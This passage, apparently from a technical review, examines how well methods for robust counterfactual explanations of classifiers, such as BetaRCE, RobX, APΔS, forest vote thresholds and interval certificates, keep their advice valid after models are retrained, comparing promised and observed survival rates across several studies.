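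On wine quality, the search had returned a counterfactual for 99.8% of requests, so about 22% of those it returned failed the second test. Selection and the strictness of the test may each explain part of this. If a counterfactual must remain valid on all 1,378 perturbed networks in a sample, one with a survival probability of 0.9998 for each network will fail 24% of the time. Kostrzewa and Zięba describe no such second test for BetaRCE.

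### What to do when the fresh test fails

If the counterfactual fails, the bank can still give it to the applicant without the guarantee. The bank can also look for another, but must not test it on the same 29 models, because searching until a counterfactual passes on both ensembles makes those models part of the search ensemble.

After a failed check, the bank can add the models from that check to the search ensemble and search again. It then has to train a new set of models for the next check.

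*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) analyses a similar procedure that solves a problem on one set of random samples, tests the solution on another, and starts again with new samples if the test fails. In one control problem, a single-round design needed 10,440 samples and took 2,790 seconds. The repetitive procedure used 2,000 samples for the design and 63,000 for the test, needed 1.27 rounds on average, and took 224 seconds. It was faster because testing a solution on a sample took much less computation than including that sample in the optimisation. A bank would not save time in the same way, because it has to train every model, whether for searching or for testing.

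Calafiore also shows that a procedure that repeats until something passes has a higher risk of returning a bad solution than a single test. If every round is independent, the probability that the final solution is bad is

P(bad and passes) / P(passes),

where both probabilities refer to one round. In the worst case for eight features, with 32 search models and 29 fresh ones, only 0.36% of counterfactuals pass the fresh test. Of those that do, 74% have a survival probability below 0.9. A bank that kept going would need about 280 rounds on average, and it would probably end up with inadequate advice that had been lucky. Repeated failures are therefore a reason to use a larger search ensemble or a wider margin.

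The bank can keep the overall risk below 5% by deciding in advance how many rounds to allow and dividing the 5% between them. With three rounds, each test can have an error rate of up to 1.67%, which requires 39 fresh models to all agree. On a single line, if the bank adds the fresh models from each failed test to the search ensemble, the chance of passing is 45% in the first round, 65% in the second and 74% in the third. The applicant then has a 95% chance of getting certified advice within three rounds, and the bank trains at most 149 models.

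## Do the promised probabilities match what happens when models are retrained?

The promised probabilities match only partly. When a counterfactual is valid for all 32 models in the ensemble, BetaRCE's posterior mean implies that it will be valid for 98.5% of further models. In the original experiments on neural networks, the observed rates were mostly between 88% and 97%. A study from April 2026 found rates as low as 79% for networks trained on separate data, while a benchmark from September 2026 found averages of 97% to 99%.

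### The original experiments

Stępka and colleagues tested BetaRCE on six tabular data sets on consumer credit (the HELOC data), diabetes, wine quality, breast cancer, cars and rice varieties. Most of their tests used neural networks with three layers of 128 units each. They split each data set into three parts, trained on two and took the cases to explain from the third, then rotated the parts. In each of the three rounds, they produced counterfactuals for 30 cases and trained 30 new models that the search had not used, which gave 3 × 30 × 30 = 2,700 pairs of a counterfactual and a new model. The observed survival rate, which the paper calls empirical robustness, is the share of these pairs in which the new model returns the promised label.

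The BetaRCE experiments tested three kinds of retraining separately: a new architecture with three to five layers of 64 to 256 units, a bootstrap sample of the training data, and a new random seed. In the main comparison, the 32 models in BetaRCE's ensemble had the same kind of change as the new models, so the tests satisfy the assumption that future models come from the same distribution as the ensemble.

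The next table gives results for the two data sets the paper discusses most. The ordinary counterfactuals come from Growing Spheres, which here also supplied BetaRCE's starting points.

| Data and kind of change | Ordinary counterfactuals | BetaRCE, required level 0.8 | BetaRCE, required level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, architecture | 93.9% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Diabetes, bootstrap | 85.2% | 90.3% | 93.7% |
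| Diabetes, seed | 85.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| HELOC, architecture | 86.2% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| HELOC, bootstrap | 79.4% | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| HELOC, seed | 75.2% | 82.6% | 90.2% |

At a required level of 0.9, BetaRCE removed between a third and three-fifths of the failures. Stępka and colleagues conclude that their bounds hold in practice. In this table, only the bootstrap result on HELOC falls short of the required level, by two percentage points, which they call negligible and attribute to the confidence setting.

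Their appendix contains larger shortfalls. With new architectures, only 85.0% of pairs survived on the car data and 85.0% on the rice data. The standard errors of those two results are more than three times as large as most of the others, which suggests that they rest on about 320 pairs instead of 2,700. The rates also varied with the base method. When DiCE, which generates several varied counterfactuals at once, supplied the starting points, the bootstrap rates at a required level of 0.9 were 88.6% on diabetes, 85.0% on breast cancer, 84.7% on wine quality, 80.7% on HELOC, and about 99% on the car and rice data.

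### Comparing the rates with the posterior

An average survival rate above 0.9 is a weak test of BetaRCE's calculation, because the calculation predicts a much higher average. At a required level of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the posterior predicts that about 1.5% of the pairs will fail. In the table, between 2.5% and 12.0% failed. The highest rate, on HELOC with bootstrap changes, was eight times the prediction.

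The setting is somewhat uncertain because the appendix labels the same runs as having a confidence of 0.9. If that was the confidence of the one-sided bound, one rejection among the 32 models would have been acceptable. Even then, the posterior mean would have been at least 95.5%, and five of the six rates are below that.

The 5% chance of error allowed by a 95% confidence level cannot explain the result on HELOC. After 32 approvals, the posterior gives only a 1% chance that p is below 0.9. Even if this 1% of counterfactuals never survived and all the others survived with probability exactly 0.9, the average survival rate would be 89%, slightly above the 88.0% in the experiment.

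The average is also the wrong test of the promise, because very robust advice can offset advice that falls short of the required level. It can also fall below that level when most of the advice meets it. If 95% of the advice had a survival probability of 0.9 and the other 5% never survived, the average would be 85.5%. The natural test is to calculate a survival rate for each counterfactual and report how many fall below 0.9. Stępka and colleagues ran each counterfactual through 30 new models, enough for a rough version of this test, but they report only averages.

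Their standard errors, of about half a percentage point, also make the averages look more precise than they are. Errors that small would be right for 2,700 independent pairs, but these pairs share 90 counterfactuals, 90 new models and three original models, so a single unusual new model affects 30 pairs at once.

Simpler classifiers came much closer to the prediction. For logistic regression under bootstrap changes, with a required level of 0.9, the observed rates were 98.8% on the breast cancer data and 98.0% on both the diabetes and the car data. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had bootstrap rates between 94.0% and 97.0% on four data sets, better than the neural networks on each. This fits the idea that the search exploits irregularities in the approved region, since logistic regression has a flat boundary.

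### What extra survival costs in distance

A method can usually raise its survival rate by proposing larger changes, so the rates mean little without the distances. Stępka and colleagues scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and added up the changes, so a distance of 1 is equivalent to moving one feature across its whole range.

The main comparison was between BetaRCE and RobX, which also starts from a base counterfactual but judges a point by the current model's scores in a neighbourhood of adjustable size around it. The table shows how far each method moved the base counterfactual and how often the result survived bootstrap changes to the model.

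| Method | Diabetes: distance | Diabetes: survival | HELOC: distance | HELOC: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobX, small neighbourhood | 0.43 | 87.2% | 1.15 | 81.4% |
| BetaRCE, required level 0.9 | 0.58 | 93.7% | 3.55 | 88.0% |
| RobX, large neighbourhood | 1.22 | 94.7% | 3.55 | 95.7% |

On diabetes, BetaRCE did almost as well as the more cautious version of RobX while moving the counterfactual less than half as far. This supports the paper's claim that BetaRCE stays closer to the advice the user originally chose. But on HELOC, the two methods moved the counterfactual equally far, and RobX's counterfactuals survived much more often. They were also closer to the applicants' original details, at a distance of 3.94 against 4.50 for BetaRCE.

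BetaRCE's lower rates are easier to justify under seed changes on HELOC. On this test, BetaRCE moved the counterfactual by 1.93 and reached 90.2%, while RobX moved it by 3.55 and reached 95.5%. A bank that requires a level of 0.9 might well prefer the shorter distance.

Methods that make no attempt at robustness, such as DiCE, can sometimes match those that do. On the diabetes dataset, 91.6% of DiCE's counterfactuals survived a new seed, compared with 90.2% of BetaRCE's. DiCE's counterfactuals required a total change of 1.00 from the original case and BetaRCE's required 0.86, so part of DiCE's advantage probably came from making larger changes.

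### Preparing for one change and meeting another

Stępka and colleagues also built the ensemble with one kind of change and tested the counterfactuals on another. They used a required level of 0.9 and averaged the results over four data sets. In each cell below, the first figure is for base counterfactuals from Growing Spheres and the second is for those from DiCE.

| Change used in the ensemble | Tested on new architectures | Tested on bootstrap models | Tested on new seeds |
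|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 91.3% / 93.7% | 86.5% / 87.5% | 92.3% / 93.0% |
| Bootstrap | 93.9% / 92.7% | 87.7% / 84.7% | 90.9% / 91.3% |
| Seed | 92.7% / 92.9% | 86.6% / 80.5% | 89.0% / 91.8% |

The lowest rate, 80.5%, occurred when the ensemble varied only the seed and the new models were trained on bootstrap samples. Stępka and colleagues describe this as a drop of about four percentage points from the 84.7% that a bootstrap ensemble achieved in the same test. The drop is 11 points from the 91.8% that the seed ensemble achieved on new seeds.

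They consider the transfer good overall. More surprisingly, three of the six rates on the diagonal are below 90%, even though the ensemble and the test models there had the same kind of change and the bounds should apply.

Matching the ensemble to the kind of model change being tested made surprisingly little difference. The matching ensemble gave the best result in only two of the six combinations of test and base method. Bootstrap models were the hardest test whatever the ensemble contained. A mismatch between the ensemble and the future model therefore cannot be the main reason for the shortfalls in this paper.

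The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The matching bootstrap rate with Growing Spheres is 87.7% here, but in the main comparison, which supposedly uses the same settings, even the four lowest of the six bootstrap rates average about 92%. The paper does not explain the gap, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of its results may not mean much.

### New models trained on separate data

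In their April 2026 study, Kostrzewa and colleagues tested BetaRCE on models trained with data not used to train the original model. They used the diabetes and HELOC data and an artificial data set with two features. They put 40% of the records in a training set, 40% in a separate pool and 20% in a test set, and repeated this five times with different splits. They then trained 30 new models on the whole original training set plus a bootstrap sample from the pool, as a bank might do when it collects new applications. They trained another 30 only on bootstrap samples from the pool.

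With neural networks and a required level of 0.9, BetaRCE's counterfactuals survived as follows.

| Data | Original data plus new data | New data only |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Diabetes | 97.2% | 85.5% |
| HELOC | 92.7% | 79.2% |

The counterfactuals and the original models are the same in both columns, so only the new models' training data can explain the difference. The applicant's case shows why we should expect a difference of about this size. Suppose, as before, that the required income varies between resamples with a standard deviation of £1,000. If the next model trains on a resample of a completely new file, three independent sampling errors separate it from the current model, one from each file and one from the resampling. The standard deviation of the change is then √3 × £1,000, or £1,732, and the £57,000 counterfactual has an 88.7% probability of surviving.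 If the bank instead adds an equally large resample of new data to its old file, the standard deviation is half that and the probability is 99.2%. The gap of 10.5 percentage points is close to the gaps of 11.7 on diabetes and 13.5 on HELOC.

The 79.2% does not prove that the bound is false. The study's main text does not state which ensemble BetaRCE used in its search, or how many models it contained. The study's own method, CROCE, used 40 models trained on bootstrap samples of the original training set. If BetaRCE used the same models or similar ones, the models in the last column are outside the distribution that its bound covers. The number of models also matters, because with 40 models BetaRCE could accept a counterfactual that one of them rejects, and the posterior mean would then be 96.3% instead of 98.8%.

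The result still matters for a bank that replaces its training data entirely. The researchers split one data set at random, so the population had not changed, yet one in five pieces of advice failed on HELOC. The rate for logistic regression also fell when the original data were left out, from 98.5% to 90.3% on HELOC and from 94.6% to 79.7% on diabetes. The 79.7% figure is hardly a stable estimate, because its standard deviation across the five splits was 18 percentage points.

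CROCE did better than BetaRCE in the harder test. On diabetes, CROCE's mildest setting required almost the same total change as BetaRCE (0.63 against 0.62), and 90.2% of its counterfactuals survived, against 85.5%. On HELOC, it required 18% more change, and 92.9% survived, against 79.2%. With CROCE's strictest setting, 99.4% survived on diabetes and 97.7% on HELOC, but this required roughly 1.6 and 1.7 times as much change as BetaRCE. CROCE's designers reported these results, although one of them, Stefanowski, had also helped develop BetaRCE.

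### The September 2026 benchmark

Methods are hard to compare across papers because researchers usually choose the model changes they test their own method on. *RobustX* describes the lack of standard tools and benchmarks as an obstacle to comparing robust counterfactual methods. Kostrzewa and Zięba tried to provide a common test, in which every method explains the same cases and is tested on the same new models.

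The benchmark has five networks on each of four data sets and 25 new models per network in each of the eight families of change, for a total of 4,000 new models. No method could use any of these models to generate counterfactuals or choose its settings. BetaRCE searched for counterfactuals using its own 32 bootstrap models, all with the same seed as the network it was explaining.

The share of changed predictions can miss movement in the scores. Bootstrap retraining changed about five times as many predictions as small random changes to the parameters did. Flipping some of the training labels changed fewer predictions than the bootstrap, but it moved the average score by 0.045, the most of any family, compared with 0.039 for the bootstrap and 0.007 for the small parameter changes.

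Parameter differences are a poor measure of how different two models are. On the breast cancer dataset, brief training on new data moved no parameter by more than about 0.008. The largest parameter differences between independently initialised bootstrap models ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that such models can make similar predictions even though their parameters are far apart.

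The next table gives the average survival rate over all eight families, with the distance from the original case in brackets. The distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical deviation from its median. ROAR-LIME and RBR are designed for shifts in the training data. RNCE and APΔS give guarantees against small parameter changes. The nearest-neighbour baseline returns an existing case with the desired outcome.

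| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| RBR | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 76.5% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.49) |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| ROAR-LIME | 94.9% (1.23) | 93.2% (1.31) | 93.1% (0.41) | 92.7% (0.48) |
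| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (2.32) | 100.0% (1.30) | 100.0% (1.37) |

BetaRCE's rate stayed above 91% in every family on every data set, including for new architectures and new seeds, which its ensemble did not contain. RNCE never fell below 95%, and neither version of RobX fell below 99.4%.

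These averages are not direct tests of BetaRCE's bound, because seven of the eight families lie outside the distribution it covers. Only the diabetes average is above 98.5%, though one might expect the others to be too, since most of those seven families change fewer predictions than the bootstrap does. The rates under the larger changes could also be lower than these averages. If all the failures on breast cancer occurred in the three families that change the most predictions, the average rate in those three would be 92%.

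Survival rates cover only the counterfactuals that a method returned and that were valid under the original model. BetaRCE returned a valid counterfactual for all but one request. APΔS ran out of time on nearly 10% of the breast cancer requests, so only 53.1% of all requests there produced a counterfactual that survived, compared with its survival rate of 58.5%. On wine quality, 27% of ROAR-LIME's counterfactuals were invalid under the original model, so only 67.8% of requests succeeded, well below the 93.1% survival rate in the table.

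On diabetes, wine quality and HELOC, BetaRCE required less change than RNCE and either version of RobX. The difference was large on wine quality, where balanced RobX required 52% more change, but only 4% on HELOC. RobX also reduced the failure rate on HELOC from 2.2% to almost nothing, which looks worth the extra 4% for the applicant. On breast cancer, RNCE required less change than BetaRCE and was more reliable.

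Some methods that produced explanations at shorter distances did nearly as well as BetaRCE on particular data sets. On HELOC, APΔS achieved 94.7% with about 40% of BetaRCE's distance. A bank might reasonably accept three more failures per hundred if its advice became less than half as demanding. But it would have to test the method first, because APΔS achieved only 58.5% on the breast cancer data set.

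A rival method's scores can depend heavily on its implementation and tuning. In Stępka and colleagues' experiments on the diabetes data set, ROAR's counterfactuals survived about 41% of the time and required an average total change of 10.9. The data set has eight features, each scaled from 0 to 1, so a change across the whole range of every feature would total only 8. Many of those counterfactuals must have described patients far outside the data. In the later benchmark, ROAR-LIME achieved 93.2% on diabetes at a distance similar to RobX's. RobX's results also improved, probably because Kostrzewa and Zięba set its stability threshold separately for each network, at values between 0.74 and 1.00. Stępka and colleagues used 0.5 in the results they report for Growing Spheres.

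### Why the studies disagree

The difference in test data explains much of the fall in the April study, but it cannot explain the shortfalls in the original study, where Stępka and colleagues drew the new models from the same distribution as the ensemble.

The search is the most likely cause of those shortfalls, because favorable predictions from the models used in the search overstate how safe the chosen point is. This would cause shortfalls even when the ensemble and the future models match, as in the original experiments. It would also explain why logistic regression came so close to the predicted 98.5%.

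However, the September benchmark used the same search, also with 32 models, and had far fewer failures. On diabetes its average over the eight families was 99.3%. Even if every failure had occurred in one family, the rate in that family would have been 94.4%, which is higher than the 93.7% Stępka and colleagues found for bootstrap changes and the 90.2% they found for new seeds. The search must therefore cause more failures in some conditions than in others.

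Network size is one possible reason. A network with three layers of 128 units has about 34,000 parameters on the diabetes data, while the benchmark's networks, with two layers of 32 units, have about 1,400. Both studies trained their networks on roughly 400 records. With so many parameters and so few records, retrained networks may differ more in the details of their boundaries. There would then be more small regions where 32 networks happen to predict the desired class but others don't. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The number of features alone doesn't explain the pattern, because in the original bootstrap tests the counterfactuals survived more often on breast cancer, with 30 features, than on HELOC, with 23.

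The studies also trained their networks differently. Stępka and colleagues used small batches of records and dropout, which randomly switched off 40% of the units at each step. Kostrzewa and Zięba processed all the records at once and do not mention dropout. The original experiments also used a smaller version of the HELOC data, with 2,502 records, and trained each network on about 1,300 of them, while the benchmark trained on 4,145. Models trained on fewer records usually vary more. An ensemble trained on the same small file should reflect that extra variation, but the search then has more disagreement between models to exploit.

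The random seed seems to have only a modest effect on whether counterfactuals survive. All the models in the benchmark's BetaRCE ensemble shared one seed, yet at least 91% of the counterfactuals survived a new one. In the original transfer tests, bootstrap ensembles prepared counterfactuals for new seeds about as well as seed ensembles did. The original paper's settings list a fixed seed of 42, which suggests that its bootstrap models also shared a seed. The April study's main text does not specify whether the seeds varied, so they could have contributed to its lower rates.

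Averaging over mild changes explains only part of why the benchmark's overall figures are higher. BetaRCE's worst result in any single family was still above 91%, while the original bootstrap rate on HELOC was 88.0%. Chance may account for a few percentage points of such differences, because the original experiments used three base models per data set and the benchmark used five.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

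One experiment could vary these factors independently on the same data. For each data set, researchers would train five small and five large base networks with the same training method. For each base network, they would build two search ensembles of 32 bootstrap models, one with a fixed seed and one with a different seed for every model.

They would then test every counterfactual on six groups of 100 new models. Three groups would keep the original seed and three would vary it. In each set of three, one group would train on resamples of the old file, one on resamples of a separate file of the same size, and one on the old file plus new records. If network size is the main cause, the large networks should do worse in all six groups. If the data source is the main cause, the rates should fall mainly in the groups that train only on the separate file.

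To measure the effect of the search, the researchers would need a comparison group of counterfactuals that the search did not choose. They could move each base counterfactual by a few distances fixed in advance and keep the results that all 32 models approve, so that both groups have the same approval count and posterior. If the searched counterfactuals survived much less often than the fixed ones, the search would be the cause. If both groups fell equally far short of 98.5%, the cause would more likely be the prior or the ensemble. The researchers should compare counterfactuals at similar distances from the base, since otherwise one group might survive more often only because it requires larger changes.

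Besides the average survival rate, they should report how many counterfactuals have a rate below 0.9. With 100 new models in each group, a counterfactual whose true survival probability is 0.98 would almost never fall below 0.9, while one at 0.8 almost always would.

The experiment would require 6,640 retrained networks for each data set, almost six times as many as the September benchmark. At five seconds each, training them all would take about nine hours per data set on one machine.

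## What other guarantees are there, and what do they assume?

BetaRCE needs dozens of retrained models because each one gives only a single approval or rejection. Other methods offer a guarantee with less training, or none, by assuming more about how the model will change. Some give a probability that the advice survives. Others guarantee that it survives for every model in a defined set, but don't estimate how likely the bank's next model is to be in that set.

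### Counting votes in a random forest

A random forest decides by majority vote among decision trees, each trained on its own bootstrap sample with a random choice of features at every split. Forel and colleagues point out that, for fixed training data, the trees are independent draws from one distribution. A bank that uses a forest of 100 trees therefore already has 100 draws and doesn't need to retrain anything.

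Let v be the probability that a newly trained tree votes to approve x. In a new forest of N trees, the number of approving votes, V, follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability v. The survival probability of the advice is then

p = P(V ≥ N/2).

If a small majority of trees classify x as approved, a large majority of forests will too. For example, if v is 0.59, a new forest of 100 trees classifies x as approved about 97% of the time.

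Forel and colleagues invert this calculation to find the vote share that the advice needs. P(V ≤ N/2) falls as v rises, so each acceptable failure rate corresponds to exactly one value of v. They use that value as a threshold, and the search must find a point where the current forest's share of approving votes reaches it. The formula counts a tie as a rejection, which makes the threshold conservative. For an even N, the threshold in SciPy is `1 - beta.ppf(failure_rate, N/2, N/2 + 1)`.

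| Survival probability wanted | Votes needed out of 100 | Votes needed out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55 | 209 |
| 90% | 57 | 214 |
| 95% | 59 | 217 |
| 99% | 62 | 224 |

These thresholds treat the current forest's vote share as v, but it is only an estimate of v. With 59 votes out of 100, the standard error is about 0.05. If v is 0.54, a new forest approves only 82% of the time. Averaging over a Jeffreys posterior for v gives a survival probability of about 91% rather than 95%.

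Forel and colleagues therefore offer a stricter threshold, which adds a multiple of the Agresti–Coull standard error to the old one. The Agresti–Coull method adds two approvals and two rejections to the data before calculating the standard error, so the error doesn't shrink to zero when the votes are unanimous. The paper is inconsistent about whether a larger value of its setting β makes the test stricter, so a bank should choose the multiple directly. With 1.645, the usual multiple for one-sided 95% confidence, the threshold for 95% survival rises from 59 votes to 67. Applying BetaRCE's Jeffreys lower bound to v also gives a threshold of 67.

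### Why ordinary forest explanations fail

An ordinary search stops as soon as half the trees predict the desired class. A fixed point with v = 0.5 would survive retraining about half the time, however many trees the forest has. Forel and colleagues tested this on eight data sets. For each, they generated 200 counterfactuals with an exact solver that finds the nearest point, then retrained the forest on the same data.

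| Data set | Ordinary counterfactuals that survived |
|---|---|
| Spam email | 17% |
| Credit card default | 27% |
| Online news | 32% |
| German credit | 35% |
| Student performance | 39% |
| Adult income | 62% |
| Phishing | 80% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% |

Five of the eight rates are well below 50%, probably because the solver finds points where this particular forest has more trees voting for approval than a typical forest would. Even a small bias could have this effect. If v were 0.45 at every counterfactual, only about 18% would survive. Forests of 400 trees did little better, with four data sets still below 50%.

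The threshold on the vote share raised survival to the chosen level on every data set except spam email, where all 57 features are continuous and the search is least constrained. The bank would need the Agresti–Coull margin for data like that.

Forel and colleagues also prove two guarantees for trees or other voters whose approved regions are convex. The first is that, as the number of voters grows, the solution found with the simple threshold converges to the truly robust counterfactual that requires the smallest change. The second applies to a finite forest, but every tree must approve the point. For eight continuous features, their formula requires 445 unanimous trees for 95% confidence that at least 90% of new trees would approve. A sharper theorem by Campi and Garatti reduces this to 129. Trees with a single split meet the convexity condition, but the experiments used trees up to four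 splits deep, whose approved regions are generally not convex.

The binomial calculation also assumes that the training data stay the same, because all the trees are trained from the same data set. When Forel and colleagues trained the first forest on 80% of the records and the second on all of them, the simple threshold missed its target on three data sets, including the two smallest, which had 395 and 1,000 records. The stricter threshold met the target on all three.

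For a bank that uses a forest and has plenty of data, this guarantee is a better choice than a Beta bound from retraining, which would need 32 new forests, or 3,200 trees. It also works for neural networks if the bank trains many independently and lets them vote. It does not work for boosted trees, because each tree depends on the ones before it. It also does not apply exactly to scikit-learn's standard forest classifier, which averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting their votes.

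### Sampling changes to the parameters

A bank with a single neural network has no ensemble, but it can change the network's parameters at random in a fraction of a second. APΔS uses such changes to test a counterfactual. It randomly draws n networks whose parameters each differ from the original by at most r, and accepts the counterfactual if all n classify it as approved.

Suppose that fewer than a share R of the networks in the range approve the counterfactual. The chance that n random ones all approve is then below Rⁿ. For confidence α, the bank sets Rⁿ = 1 − α, which gives

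n = ln(1 − α) / ln R.

With R = 0.995 and α = 0.999, this is 6.9078/0.0050125, or about 1,378.1. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* uses 1,378, though strictly this should be rounded up to 1,379. The paper also gives the share of networks that may reject the counterfactual as 0.05, but it should be 0.005.

The formula is the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous ensemble. APΔS can use a much higher level than BetaRCE because it does not have to train its networks.

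APΔS also searches for the largest r that a counterfactual can tolerate. It starts at 0.0001 and doubles r until some network rejects the point, then narrows the limit by repeatedly halving the range. Finding a limit near 0.1 takes about 22 tests, each with new networks. Each test has at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing, so the chance of any wrong pass is at most about 2.2%, which lowers the confidence from 99.9% for one test to about 98% for the whole search.

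The researchers checked the method on a network small enough to analyse completely. Using APΔS, they estimated that at least 90% of networks would approve the counterfactual for r = 0.115. They then divided the whole range of parameters into smaller boxes and confirmed that every network in about 92% of the boxes would approve it. They could not decide the rest.

The method's weak point is that it assumes an update resembles a random change to each parameter, while training moves parameters together in directions that reduce the error on the data. A new seed can produce a network with completely different parameters, which helps explain why APΔS did badly on new seeds in the breast cancer benchmark. The method is better than a Beta bound when the bank only fine-tunes its network, has measured how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and wants a very high level such as 0.995.

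### Certifying every network in a range

Sampling can miss a rare network that rejects the applicant. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, 2024) avoid this by replacing each parameter with an interval and calculating the lowest score that any combination of values can produce. If that score is high enough for approval, every network within those intervals approves the applicant, and the guarantee needs no confidence level.

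They illustrate their definitions with a model that approves a case if −x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. We can think of x₁ as debt and x₂ as income, both rescaled. The model rejects (0.7, 0.5), and the nearest counterfactual that changes only income is (0.7, 0.7), with a score of exactly 0. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score at that point is −1.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.14, so the certificate fails. At (0.7, 0.86) the lowest score is 0.004, so every model in the range approves.

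The calculation is harder for a neural network, because hidden units switch on and off as the weights change. Jiang and colleagues represent each switch as a 0-or-1 variable and use a mixed-integer solver. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees* proves that deciding whether networks in the range disagree about a case is NP-complete, so probably no exact method stays fast for large networks.

A certificate of this kind is also much stricter than a sample. Suppose a score depends equally on 1,000 weights, and moving any one of them by r changes the score by one unit. If all 1,000 move by r in the harmful direction, the score falls by 1,000 units. If each moves at random by up to r in either direction, the standard deviation of the total change is only about 18 units. No practical sample would contain the worst case, which is about 55 standard deviations from the mean. The applicant has to make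 a larger change to guard against that case.

The certificate covers every network in the range, so it holds for whichever point the search returns. A bank can therefore test thousands of candidates against the same intervals without the fresh ensemble that BetaRCE requires. *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) builds the worst-case test into the search. RNCE, another method by Jiang and colleagues, looks for a nearby training case that passes the test.

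But the bank has to know r in advance. The APΔS researchers generated 50 certified counterfactuals on each of four data sets and retrained the networks with additional data. The largest parameter change was two to 26 times the certified r. Every counterfactual survived, but the certificates did not cover those updates. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* argues more generally that such limits are hard to estimate and often too restrictive.

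Interval certificates make the most sense when the bank controls the update and can enforce the limit on parameter changes, for example by refusing to deploy a fine-tuned network that exceeds it. The bank could then guarantee approval, which it can't do with a Beta bound.

### Large changes that leave predictions alone

A limit on parameters can exclude harmless updates. If two hidden units in a network swap places, along with all their connections, many parameters may change a great deal while every prediction stays the same. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore place their conditions on the predictions. They call a model change "naturally occurring" if it meets three:

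- For any fixed x, the average score over possible new models equals the current score.
- The scores of all the models change at a limited rate as x changes. The limit is called a Lipschitz constant, γ.
- The scores vary little between models at points that resemble the training data.

To judge a counterfactual x, they draw k points xᵢ from a normal distribution around it and calculate its stability:

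R(x) = the average of m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖,

where m is the current model and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two points. They prove that a counterfactual with high enough stability remains valid with high probability after a naturally occurring change.

Since γ is usually unknown, the observed difference |m(x) − m(xᵢ)| replaces the second term. Suppose two counterfactuals both score 0.8. Four points sampled around the first score 0.85, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, which gives a stability of 0.8 − 0.025 = 0.775. Four points sampled around the second score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, which gives 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. The second is less stable because the score drops steeply nearby, which can't be seen from its own score of 0.8.

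The practical measure is more lenient than the theorem's. By the definition of γ, the observed difference is at most γ‖x − xᵢ‖, so a point can reach the threshold under the practical measure but not under the theorem's.

The first condition is also doubtful for a counterfactual found by search. Searches favour points that the current model happens to score too high, and new models will tend to score those points lower on average. The forest results suggest how strong this effect can be.

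Hamman and colleagues also show that no method can protect against a deliberately targeted change, because for any counterfactual someone can build an almost identical model that rejects it. The guarantees for natural changes don't carry over to bounded parameter changes. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees* gives an example in which a counterfactual scores 0.52, but random changes of up to 0.3 in each weight raise its average score, so the first condition fails.

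Stability requires only predictions from the current model, so it suits a bank or outside auditor that cannot retrain the model. It is more useful for choosing between counterfactuals than for giving an applicant a survival probability.

### Limiting how far a Bayesian model moves

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is an average over networks drawn from that distribution. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses this kind of network to bound the prediction after an update. Its method, PSCE, searches for a point where the probability of the target class is high on average, for instance at least 0.95, and varies little between networks.

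Let π₁ be the average probability before the update and π₂ the average afterwards. The bound is

π₂ ≥ π₁ − 2√(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new parameter distribution from the old one. D is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they move apart.

The proof has two steps. The prediction is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot change much if the distribution over networks hardly changes. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most √(D/2).

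In one example, Duell and Fan trained a network on 95% of the breast cancer training data and updated it with another 1%. The probability at the counterfactual was 0.9977 before the update, and D was 0.00033. The bound is therefore 0.9977 − 0.0257 = 0.9720, and the actual probability after the update was 0.9981. For a counterfactual whose probability starts at 0.95, the bound stays above 0.5 if D is at most about 0.101.

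The factor of 2 in the bound is unnecessary. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation distance, so π₂ ≥ π₁ − √(D/2). This raises the bound in the example to 0.985, and the limit on D for a counterfactual at 0.95 from 0.101 to 0.405.

Even the improved limit allows only tiny updates, because D adds up over all the parameters. If a network has 1,000 parameters, each with an independent normal distribution, and an update moves each mean by a tenth of its standard deviation, then D is 5 and both versions of the bound are below zero, which makes them uninformative. To keep D under 0.405, each mean could move by only about 3% of its standard deviation. Duell and Fan kept D small by updating only the final layer at a very low learning rate, and they acknowledge that the bound is informative only for small changes.

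They also bound the variance between networks after the update, by adding 6√(D/2) to the old limit. In the breast cancer example, this raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.087. But any quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of at least 0.972 has a variance of at most 0.027, so the first bound already implies a tighter limit.

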